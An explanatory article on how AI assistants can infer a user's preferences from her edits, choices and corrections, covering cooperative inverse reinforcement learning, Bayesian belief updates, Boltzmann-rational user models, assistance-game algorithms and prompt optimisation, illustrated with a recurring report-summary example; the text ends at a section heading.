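# Learning a User's Preferences from Interaction: Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Prompt Optimisation

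## What it means to learn preferences from interaction

Preference learning from interaction is the study of how an AI assistant, such as a chatbot, a writing tool or a household robot, can infer what a user wants from what the user does while working with it. Users rarely state all their preferences beforehand, so the assistant has to infer the rest. Two approaches to this are cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and prompt optimisation. In CIRL, the assistant keeps a probability estimate of the user's goals and revises it after each thing the user does. Prompt optimisation rewrites the instructions given to the assistant's underlying model without changing the model itself.

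Suppose a user asks an assistant every morning to summarise a long report. She wants about five lines that she can read before a meeting but has never said so, and the assistant returns a full page. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, studied cases like this and gave two reasons why users don't state their preferences: they may not be fully aware of them, and they may leave the ones they are aware of out of the request. The assistant therefore has to rely on other evidence of what the user wants.

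- Her requests. "Summarise this" fixes the task and leaves the length open. Its style is a poor clue, since a terse prompt does not imply a wish for a terse answer, as Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *UPSHIFT*.
- Her edits. If she cuts the page to five lines before sending it on, the assistant can compare the two versions. But the cut may mean that she likes short summaries, that the deleted paragraphs were wrong, or that today's recipient had no time.
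- Her acceptances. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that suggests reusable fragments of earlier prompts and records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each one. Fragments that she often rejects in a given situation lose priority in similar ones.
- Her comparisons. Given two drafts, she picks one. The assistant learns which she prefers, though not by how much.
- Her answers to questions. Users cannot realistically foresee every detail an assistant will need, according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), and a question can bring up a point she had overlooked.
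- Her corrections. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects that she wanted YES or NO only. That objection contains the remedy. "Too long" does not, and *LiveAsset* (2026) draws attention to corrections of this sort, which identify a fault and leave the desired result unsaid.

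The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that direct statements of preference are the most informative evidence, but that users supply few of them. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that language models scored noticeably lower on every measure as preferences were expressed less directly. The test used open-ended questions and four ways of expressing a preference, from a plain statement to a remark about a past experience.

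### Choice, statement, reflection and intention

It matters what we take all of this to be evidence of. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might serve: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. For a single user and her summaries, four notions matter most.

Her revealed preferences are the ranking of options that would explain what she *chooses*. On a hectic morning she may forward the full page because trimming it takes longer, and her choice then favours the long version. Her literal request is what she *says*, and a one-word summary would arguably satisfy it. Her informed preference is what she would *approve on reflection*. If she learned that the five-line versions kept dropping budget warnings, she might ask for eight lines. The result she *intends* when she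 makes the request is to walk into the meeting knowing the main findings after half a minute's reading.

Learning a user's preferences here means learning what the user intends. The user's choices, statements and second thoughts are evidence of that intention, but none of them can replace it as the target.

There are strong reasons not to take choices as the target. Gabriel notes that people choose things that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction, and that people adapt to deprivation by wanting less. Behaviour also reveals preferences only about situations people actually meet, which excludes most emergencies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or endorsing it. Informed preferences avoid some of these errors, but somebody has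 to decide which parts of the user's behaviour to treat as mistakes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) places ordinary inverse reinforcement learning under revealed preferences and places methods that try to remove cognitive biases under informed preferences.

Gabriel points out that a person can intend something misinformed or harmful, so developers aim at more than intention. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, defines helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and distinguishes it from naive instruction-following. Serving the user's intention and being helpful in this broader sense amount to the same thing when the only question is how long a summary should be, but they differ if she wants a summary that will mislead her colleagues.

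The user may also have no preference to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and build preferences on the spot from whatever is salient. When they removed the least consistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people probably do hold stable preferences where one output is clearly better than another. Our user may well have a firm intention about length and none about bold headings, so the assistant would learn very little by asking her about headings. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a general assistant should be held to the normative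 ideal of a good assistant and not to one person's preferences. That objection is strongest for broad or contested matters. For a recurring task with a recognisable purpose, such as the morning summary, intention is a workable target.

### Basic terms

A *reward function* assigns each outcome a number that measures how good it is. Suppose only the summary's length matters, and let θ be the number of lines the user wants. A simple reward function is then R = −|L − θ|, where L is the summary's length in lines. If θ = 5, a six-line summary scores −1 and a forty-line page scores −35. The assistant cannot see θ, which is called the *reward parameter*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as "five lines for reports, a page for contracts".

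A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard model of acting over time. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. Given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on earlier history. In the example, the state includes the report on the screen and the action is the summary. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply MDPs to language models by treating the prompt as the state and the response as the action.

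In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the agent cannot see the whole state and receives observations that depend on it. The report is in plain view; θ is not. The agent therefore keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possibilities, and updates it by *Bayes' rule*, which multiplies the old probability of each possibility by how likely that possibility made the new observation, and then rescales so that everything sums to one:

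b′(θ) = P(u | θ) b(θ) / Σ P(u | θ′) b(θ′)

Here u is what the user did, and the sum runs over all candidate values θ′. The general formula in Kaelbling and colleagues also has a term for possible changes in the hidden state since the last observation. That term drops out if θ stays fixed, that is, if we assume her taste does not change.

Suppose the assistant initially gives θ = 5 and θ = 40 equal probability, and that a user who wants five lines trims a full-page summary on 60% of mornings, while a user who wants forty does so on 10%. After one cut, the probability of θ = 5 rises from 0.5 to 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86. A second cut raises it to 0.97. If the user forwards the third page untouched, it falls only to 0.94, because busy people who like short summaries sometimes do that too. The 60% and 10% are assumptions that make up the *user model*, and different figures would lead to a different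 belief after the same three mornings.

A language model's *weights* are the numbers that training sets, billions of them in a large model. They are *frozen* if nobody changes them after training. A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's messages. The one in *Edit Recommendation* (2026) instructs the model to anticipate the user's next edit request. For the summary user, the system prompt might include "Keep summaries to about five lines". If the weights are frozen, that line can be the only difference between her assistant and everyone else's.

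### Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. According to the forum LessWrong, Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, partly because the reward functions of humans and animals aren't directly visible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first step-by-step treatment. The learner records somebody's behaviour, assumes it is optimal, works out which reward functions would make it optimal, and picks one.

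The last step is necessary because many reward functions always fit the observed behaviour. For example, if every outcome has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell used a heuristic that prefers the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Later versions replace the assumption of optimal behaviour with Boltzmann rationality, which assumes only that the agent is more likely to choose better options.

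In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) find two flaws in the natural approach of building an assistant that watches the user, infers her reward function and acts on it.

First, the assistant should not adopt the user's reward function as its own. A robot that learns that people want coffee in the morning should not start seeking coffee for itself. The designer can easily prevent this by giving the assistant one fixed objective, to maximise the *user's* reward. What the assistant learns about how she likes her coffee or her summaries then only makes it better at pursuing that objective.

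The second, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if no one were learning from them, and efficient behaviour is often a poor way to teach. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee in front of a robot never shows it where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot has stood too long on the hotplate. A good teacher would stop and explain, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that learns to navigate a grid. The robot learned little from an expert's direct route except where the highest reward was. Its estimate improved when the route was designed to teach and passed through both areas of high reward. Similarly, the summary user can silently trim each page, which is quickest for her today, or spend a minute explaining that she reads the summaries on the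 way into a meeting, but ordinary IRL does not account for such explanations.

### A belief or a text

CIRL addresses the second flaw by making the user a participant. The user and assistant play a game with one shared reward, which only the user knows at the start, so both can get more reward if she teaches and the assistant learns. The assistant carries its belief over θ from one morning to the next.

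The other approach stores the learned preference as text. Gao and colleagues have a language model read a user's edit, describe the preference that would explain it ("bullet points", say), and add that description to later prompts. They leave the weights frozen because fine-tuning, or further training, for millions of separate users would be expensive and could invalidate the safety testing a model passes before release. The user can also read the description and correct it. Prompt optimisation more broadly searches over whole sets of instructions and keeps those that score better. GEPA, for example, has a language model reflect on failures and propose new prompts.

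After two cuts, the belief puts 97% on five lines and 3% on forty. The remaining 3% is useful because it may justify a question before an important summary. The sentence "prefers summaries of about five lines" leaves out this uncertainty unless somebody writes it in, but it can be extended with a condition nobody planned for, such as "except contracts, which she reads in full". The belief covers only the possibilities its designer allowed, so if θ is a number of lines, it cannot represent a dislike of tables, however much evidence there is.

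Wang and colleagues personalise a frozen model by adjusting its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text). They compare the activations in the model's first reply with those after follow-ups such as "make it shorter", average the difference over a user's conversations, and add that average to the activations when the model answers a new query. They reason that a single follow-up may reflect a change of topic or a factual slip, but a pattern that recurs across conversations is more likely to reflect a preference. In a test with 40 simulated users, the best setting raised the smaller of two models from 1364.0 to 1605.2 on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. Both the users and the judge were language models working from written profiles, so the gain is evidence about simulated preferences, and human users may be less regular.

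Both approaches differ from the usual way of training a language model on human preferences, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, many people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a single reward model to the pooled results, then train the language model's weights to score well on it. As Liu and colleagues explain, the standard reward model assumes that all raters share the same preferences, but they plainly do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that suits one user but is too verbose for another, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a dataset covering 1,500 people from 75 countries, as evidence that such preferences are subjective and depend on context. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that pooling ranks responses by Borda count, which measures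 how often each one beats the others on average and ignores how strongly raters feel. If seven raters in ten gain one point from a full-page summary and three lose ten, the page wins the comparison even though it lowers the group's average score by 2.3 points. CIRL and written preferences instead use one person's behaviour to serve that person. Pooled ratings still have some influence, however, because the frozen model behind a personal prompt has usually been through RLHF already, so the full-page summary our user receives on the first morning may be what the majority of raters liked.

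## Treating assistance as a game with a shared reward

CIRL is a game in which the user and the assistant share one reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer must design incentives for employees who have their own desires. CIRL assumes that the assistant has no desires of its own, so it can fail the user only through ignorance of θ or poor planning. CIRL includes no method for building an assistant that satisfies this assumption.

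### The rules of the game

A CIRL game consists of six parts:

M = ⟨S, {U, A}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of states of the world, which both players can see.
- U and A are the actions open to the user and to the assistant.
- T(s′ | s, u, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the user does u and the assistant does a in state s.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, u, a; θ) is the reward that both players receive.
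- P₀ is the probability distribution over the initial state and θ. Both players know it.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

The game starts with an initial state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. Only the user sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward, and see what the other did. The next state is then drawn from T, and the process repeats with θ unchanged. The assistant's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on past rewards, because they might reveal θ.

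The shared reward gives the user a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, so the reward function need not mention either activity. An earlier model of assistance by Fern and colleagues (2014) treated the user as part of the environment, so she had no such reason to teach. An assistant that is uncertain about θ can also have a reason to let the user switch it off, as the off-switch game illustrates.

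### From two players to one

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. In general, finding the best pair in a cooperative game is very hard. If both players make private observations, each has to plan for everything the other might have seen, and the running time of general algorithms grows doubly exponentially. In CIRL the only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker.

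A hypothetical coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the user a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The user then applies the rule to her own θ. For example, if she wants either five lines or forty, and can either trim a summary or forward it untouched, there are four possible rules. A single action reveals θ if the rule is "trim if θ = 5, forward if θ = 40", but reveals nothing about θ if the rule is "trim whatever θ is".

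The hidden state of this POMDP is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states. With a thousand possible reports and two possible lengths, there are 2,000 hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same total reward. Solving the POMDP therefore gives an optimal pair.

The assistant's belief about θ is therefore a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it contains everything from the past that matters for acting well. In a POMDP, what happens next depends on the current state and not on how that state arose, so the best action depends on the history only through the probability of each hidden state. In CIRL the assistant observes the state s, so it only needs to track the probability of each θ. An assistant that has seen two trims and one forwarded page can forget their order and keep the single figure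 of 0.94.

The user's policy in the optimal pair depends on the same belief, because how much she should teach depends on how wrong the assistant is. This is demanding, since she has to know roughly what the assistant currently believes.

### Paperclips and staples

In a small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a user and an assistant make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The user first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The reward is the total value to the user of all the items, including those she made.

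The assistant's decision is the easier one. It will get no more evidence and the reward is linear in θ, so it should act as if θ equalled the mean of its belief. Ninety paperclips are worth 90θ, ninety staples are worth 90(1 − θ), and fifty of each are worth 50 whatever θ is, so the mixed batch is best if the mean lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose the user behaves as an expert demonstrator, maximising the reward from her own two items as if the assistant were not there. Two staples earn 2(1 − θ), one of each earns 1, and two paperclips earn 2θ. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. When the assistant sees two staples, its belief about θ becomes uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples.

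This works poorly at θ = 0.49, where the user values the two items almost equally. Her two staples are worth 1.02 and the assistant's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each item instead, hers are worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but the assistant then takes θ to be 0.5 and makes 50 of each, raising the total to 51.

One of each is her best choice when 51 is more than both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). If she follows this policy, the assistant has no reason to change its replies, because one of each still implies a mean θ of 0.5 and two staples now imply a mean of about 0.22. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, so the two policies form an *equilibrium*.

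| The user makes | Expert demonstrator | Equilibrium | The assistant then makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | θ below 0.5 | θ below 41/92 | 90 staples |
| 1 of each | θ exactly 0.5 | θ from 41/92 to 51/92 | 50 of each |
| 2 paperclips | θ above 0.5 | θ above 51/92 | 90 paperclips |

The average total over all values of θ is 69 with the expert demonstrator and about 69.27 in equilibrium. The gain is small because teaching changes the outcome for only 11% of the possible values. It is still close to the largest gain possible, since an assistant that knew θ from the start would average about 69.28. An assistant that ignored the user would average 51.5.

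The example proves that expert demonstration is not always the user's best reply to ordinary IRL, even though ordinary IRL is the assistant's best reply to an expert demonstrator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach the assistant.

### What teaching is worth on a larger problem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in the grid navigation task, using a simulated user and robot. The user steered for the first half of the time. The robot then started from a random square and steered itself. The reward at each square was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, and θ was the list of weights. Each feature was strongest at a known point on the map and weaker further away. The robot estimated θ with maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the user favours better routes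 but doesn't always take the best one.

The expert user simply maximised her own reward. The teaching user chose the route τ with the highest value of

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

In this formula, φ(τ) is the amount of each feature that the route collects, and φ_θ is the amount the robot would expect from a user with the true θ. The first part favours routes with high reward. The second penalises routes that would give the robot a false impression, and η sets the balance between the two. The robot assumes that users vary their routes, so φ_θ is an average over many routes. A teacher who can show only one route therefore has to choose one whose feature amounts are close to that average.

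The robot had lower regret after teaching than after expert demonstration over 500 randomly drawn values of θ, with both 3 and 10 features. Its estimate of the reward was also closer to the truth on two other measures. Teaching helped more on these measures with 3 features, presumably because three weights are easier to teach than ten. The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each route. No human user knows this, so people may achieve less by teaching.

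A follow-up experiment varied λ, which sets how close to optimal the robot expects the user to be. At λ = 0, the robot assumes that she moves at random, so it learns nothing from her route. At very high λ, it expects her to take the single best route for her θ, but many values of θ share the same best route, so the robot can't identify hers from the route she takes. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ. A robot that allows for some imperfection can learn from a detour, because the user is more likely to go past a second patch of reward if she values it.

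### Making the game cheaper to solve

The reduction produces a POMDP with many choices at each step. The coordinator has to choose one of |U|^|Θ| rules for the user and one of |A| actions for the assistant. With three actions each and six possible values of θ, that makes 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 combinations, and the computation that exact POMDP methods need grows steeply with the number of choices. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to leave the user's rules out of the search.

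Their algorithm plans backwards from the last step, as POMDP methods commonly do. By the time it evaluates a plan for the assistant, it has already worked out how the plan continues after each thing the user might do. The user knows both the state and θ, so the algorithm can calculate her best action for each θ directly and doesn't need to try every rule:

V(s, θ; σ) = R(s, θ) + γ max over u of Σ T(s′ | s, u, a) V(s′, θ; σᵤ)

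Here σ is a plan that begins with the assistant's action a, σᵤ is the rest of the plan if the user does u, V is the expected total reward from following a plan, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. The planner now has to compare only the assistant's three actions instead of 2,187 combinations. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal and that the computation in each planning step falls by a factor of |U|^|Θ|.

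Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking game. In each turn, the user and the assistant each add one ingredient or do nothing, and both score 1 if they make the dish the user wants. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took 394.5 seconds to solve the game and the new one took 0.11. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds. The same idea also speeds up approximate planners, and the team solved one game with about ten billion states. A real kitchen is still far more complicated. AssistanceZero, a later system, uses approximate methods to play larger assistance games.

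Their other improvement concerns the user's rationality. The original reduction assumes that she always picks the best action, an assumption that appears in the formula as the maximum over u. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over her possible actions, weighted by the probabilities in a user model. The only restriction is that these probabilities depend on Q(s, u; θ), the total reward she can expect after action u given what the assistant will do next. Boltzmann rationality meets the condition, with

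P(u | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, u; θ))

where a higher β means that she picks the best action more reliably. The assistant can then plan for a user who makes mistakes, provided that she makes roughly the mistakes in the model.

### Actions as signals

In ordinary IRL, an action is evidence about θ because it serves the user's goal. In a CIRL solution, the assistant can also learn from what the user chose not to do, because she knew it was watching. Suppose she wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and the assistant first adds meat. If she ignores the assistant's uncertainty, she may well add bread, which both dishes need. In the solution that Malik and colleagues computed, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the assistant can infer that she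 would have added tomatoes for soup, so it makes the sandwich. The simulated pair made the right dish every time, whereas pairs that used ordinary IRL failed in up to half of attempts.

A user who chooses her actions partly for what they convey is *pedagogic*, and an assistant that interprets them in that light is *pragmatic*, like a listener who hears "it's cold in here" as a request to shut the window. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) builds both into the user model. The user follows the Boltzmann rule, but the value of each action includes its effect on the assistant's belief. That effect depends on how probable the assistant thinks the action is under each θ, so the definition is circular. The solution therefore has to be a *fixed point*, a set of action probabilities and interpretations that are consistent with each other.

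Fisac and colleagues compared this with ordinary IRL in a simulated kitchen with four recipes. At β = 5, the pragmatic assistant and pedagogic user made the right dish 97% of the time, against 46% under IRL. At β = 1, where the user's choices are much noisier, they succeeded 29% of the time, against 24% under IRL, so her choices work as signals only when she is fairly reliable. The simulated users behaved exactly as the assistant's model assumed.

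Experiments provide some evidence that people do teach. *Showing versus Doing* (2026; first presented at a conference in 2016) models a demonstrator who prefers routes from which an observer would infer the right reward. In two experiments, people took different routes when showing a task than when simply doing it, as the model predicted. Some walked back and forth over safe tiles to show that the tiles were safe. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) reanalysed data from 60 participants and found that the teaching model fit better for 70% of those told to teach. The other 30% looked more like people who were just doing the task.

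Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of assistant. Ten of them preferred the CIRL assistant, but it clearly did better only in the hardest version of the task, which had five recipes. The participants knew which assistant expected to learn from them, and ten had technical backgrounds, so ordinary users would probably be less ready to teach than they were.

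### Agreement after one round

The fixed point is hard to compute because the assistant has to plan over every belief it might come to hold. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which the user and the assistant need to reason about each other only once. In the paper's example, a user and a robot are building a structure out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns a point and a wrong block loses one.

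Consider first a robot that uses ordinary IRL, and so assumes that the user ignores it. If she wants the wide shape, she places her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, both positions are correct, so she chooses the side half the time. Let b be the robot's initial probability that she wants the wide shape. After it sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

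and the probability can't go higher than this however rational the robot assumes she is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*. If b is 0.2, the ceiling is one third, so the robot still expects the tall shape and places its block on top. If she puts her own block on top, the robot puts its block at the side. She gets the tall shape in both cases, and nothing she can do will produce the wide one.

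A user who wants the tall shape is no longer indifferent between the two positions once she considers how the robot will reply. A block on top leaves the robot in no doubt about her goal, whereas one at the side carries a small risk that the robot will add another there. She therefore starts on top, so only a user who wants the wide shape starts at the side. A robot that follows this reasoning is certain of the user's goal after one move, as long as it did not rule that goal out beforehand.

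Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for a game of any length, under two conditions. Every goal must have signalling actions that it shares with no other goal, and using them must not reduce the reward below what it would be if the robot already knew the goal. The block game meets both conditions, but the paperclips game meets neither, because three actions can't label infinitely many values of θ, and the user's signal at θ = 0.49 reduces the reward by 0.02.

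The proof also assumes a perfectly rational user, but she may gain very little by starting on top. If b = 0.2 and she expects the robot to choose rather noisily (β = 1), the top is worth 0.44 points more to her than the side. If she expects a much more consistent robot (β = 10), the difference shrinks to about 0.0025 points, which a person could easily overlook.

If she does overlook it, the pragmatic robot misreads her. Suppose that 20% of users want the wide shape, as the robot initially believes. The IRL robot builds the wrong shape for 20% of users, whether or not they teach. The pragmatic robot makes no errors with users who teach, but it is wrong 40% of the time with users who don't, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff, expecting teaching from a user who doesn't teach is at least as bad as not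 expecting it from a user who does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what the user does, so she has more control over the outcome even if its model of her is inaccurate. This seems right for someone who works with the same assistant every day and learns how it reacts, but it is less persuasive for a first-time user.

### Learning a code without prior agreement

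An optimal pair of policies is the best that two players can do if they agree on a joint plan before the user learns θ. Real users and assistants never make such an agreement, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible" to program both players with a set plan. This is a problem because there may be several plans, each of which works only if both players follow it. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a user presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours is the obvious code, but the opposite code works just as well if both players use it.

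The paperclips game also has an opposite code, in which two staples mean that the user wants paperclips. She loses a little reward by making the wrong items, but if both players use this code, the average total is still about 68.3. If she uses the natural code and the assistant uses the opposite one, the average drops to about 24.8, less than half of what they would earn if the assistant ignored her. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to converge on whichever convention stands out. This helps with coloured buttons, but it is less clear which convention stands out when a user deletes a paragraph.

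*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two players can learn a code as they play. The game repeats for T rounds, and θ can change between rounds. In each round the user sees θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant observes this reward, unlike in CIRL. In practice, a rating or other proxy would have to replace the reward. Each round is also a separate task, so the results don't yet extend to long tasks with a single fixed θ.

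The measure of success is *assistance regret*:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

The best fixed pair is the one that would have earned the most reward over all rounds, and α is the share of that reward that the players aim for. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that achieve α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, with regret per round that shrinks towards zero.

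The user's algorithm uses past values of θ to compute a good plan for both players, and changes that plan only rarely. The user follows her half of it. The assistant's algorithm keeps a separate record for each user action and favours the responses that have recently earned the most reward after that action. Because the user's plan is stable, the assistant has time to discover its own half by trial and error. The assistant's algorithm is easy to program, but a person would have to follow the user's algorithm at least roughly, and nobody has tested whether people do.

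The 63% figure comes from diminishing returns. A code is a set of pairs, each linking a user action to a response, and for any θ the code is worth as much as its best pair. Adding a pair therefore helps less the more pairs the code already contains. This property is called *submodularity*, and efficient methods for such problems can guarantee a share of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Suppose each response satisfies a set of preferences and the user has k signals. The assistant can then use at most k different responses, so finding the best code means finding the k sets that together cover the most preferences. Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard.

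A 63% share can be less than the players would get if the assistant ignored the user. In the paperclips game, the two values are about 43.8 and 51.5. A computer can solve a game this small by checking all 27 of the assistant's possible policies, so the hardness result matters only for games with many actions and many possible preferences.

Learning may also be slow. Without any prior agreement, total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the players need 16 times as many rounds to halve the regret per round. With three actions on each side, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls to a tenth of a point per round only after about 66 million rounds. Actual learning could be much faster, because the bound has to hold for the worst possible sequence of preferences. If the players start with a shared table that translates sequences of user actions into assistant policies,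 total regret grows roughly as T^(1/2), and halving the regret per round takes only four times as many rounds. The user can then spell out a change of plan, so the assistant doesn't have to discover it. But such a table is itself a prior agreement, and it isn't known whether players can reach the faster rate without one.

All of these guarantees require the sequence of user preferences to be fixed in advance. The preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to the interaction. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show what can happen otherwise in a game with three possible preferences and two signals. The players score a point if the assistant guesses the preference correctly, and an adversary watches them play and chooses each new preference. Because the user and the assistant choose their policies independently, there is always at least one preference that they will communicate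 with probability at most one half, and the adversary picks it. The best fixed pair of policies would give up on the rarest preference and be right at least two thirds of the time, so the players fall behind it by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play.

A real user's preferences may well respond to the assistant, even though she isn't an adversary. After a month of five-line summaries, she may find ten lines tedious, even if she would have been happy with ten at the start. The guarantees don't cover this case. The impossibility proof doesn't settle it either, because it assumes that preferences change in the most damaging way possible, while hers are moving towards what the assistant already provides.

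## Choosing a model of how the user behaves

Two assistants can watch the same user for months and reach opposite conclusions about what she wants if they assume different models of how she behaves. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality.

### The Boltzmann formula

The Boltzmann rule given earlier for single actions works for a choice from any set of options C. The probability that the user chooses option c is

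P(c | θ, C) = exp(β R(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β R(c′; θ))

where R(c; θ) is the reward from option c and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If she wants five lines and sees drafts of six and eight lines, their rewards are −1 and −3. At β = 0 she picks at random. At β = 0.5 she picks the six-line draft 73% of the time, and at β = 2 she picks it 98% of the time. Only differences in reward matter, so she makes more mistakes on close calls than on easy ones.

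Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the Boltzmann formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If the user's average reward falls short of the best possible by a fixed amount, and her choices are otherwise as random as they can be, then her choices follow the formula, with a lower β for a larger shortfall. This makes the formula a sensible default for someone who knows nothing else about the user's mistakes, but the derivation is not evidence that her mistakes are random.

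The formula also implies that the relative probability of two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer. Suppose the user is equally likely to choose a five-line draft or a full page. If the assistant adds another five-line draft that differs by one word, the page's probability under the formula falls from a half to a third, although she would presumably still choose the page about half the time. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that the assistant can't learn which options substitute for each other in this way from choices between pairs, however many it collects, but can learn it from choices of the best of three.

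### Reading behaviour as a choice

Users do much more than pick from lists. Jeon and colleagues extend the formula to other behaviour by asking what else the user could have done. Their method uses a set of options, which may be implicit, and a *grounding function*, which links each option to what the assistant would do as a result. The grounding function is necessary because the reward belongs to the resulting behaviour, not to the sentence or button press itself. For the summary user, the method works roughly as follows.

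- She picks one of two drafts. The options are the two drafts, and she can see both.
- She edits a draft. The assistant can treat this as a choice of the edited text over the original, or as a choice over every text she could have produced. The larger set gives much stronger evidence, but only if she really did consider all those texts.
- She writes "shorter, please". The options are the instructions she might have given, and each one stands for the summaries that would satisfy it. A blank page would satisfy this one, but if she had wanted a blank page she would have asked for it.
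- She gives a thumbs-down. People tend to judge a result against what they expected, so the assistant should read this as a preference for the summary she expected over the one she got.
- She does nothing. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on. By the same reasoning, a user who forwards a summary untouched has chosen to leave it alone when she could have edited it.

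The assistant can combine several kinds of behaviour by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. It can also learn from which kind the user chose. For example, if a user switches a robot off instead of correcting it, that suggests a correction would not have been enough.

### When the assumed options are wrong

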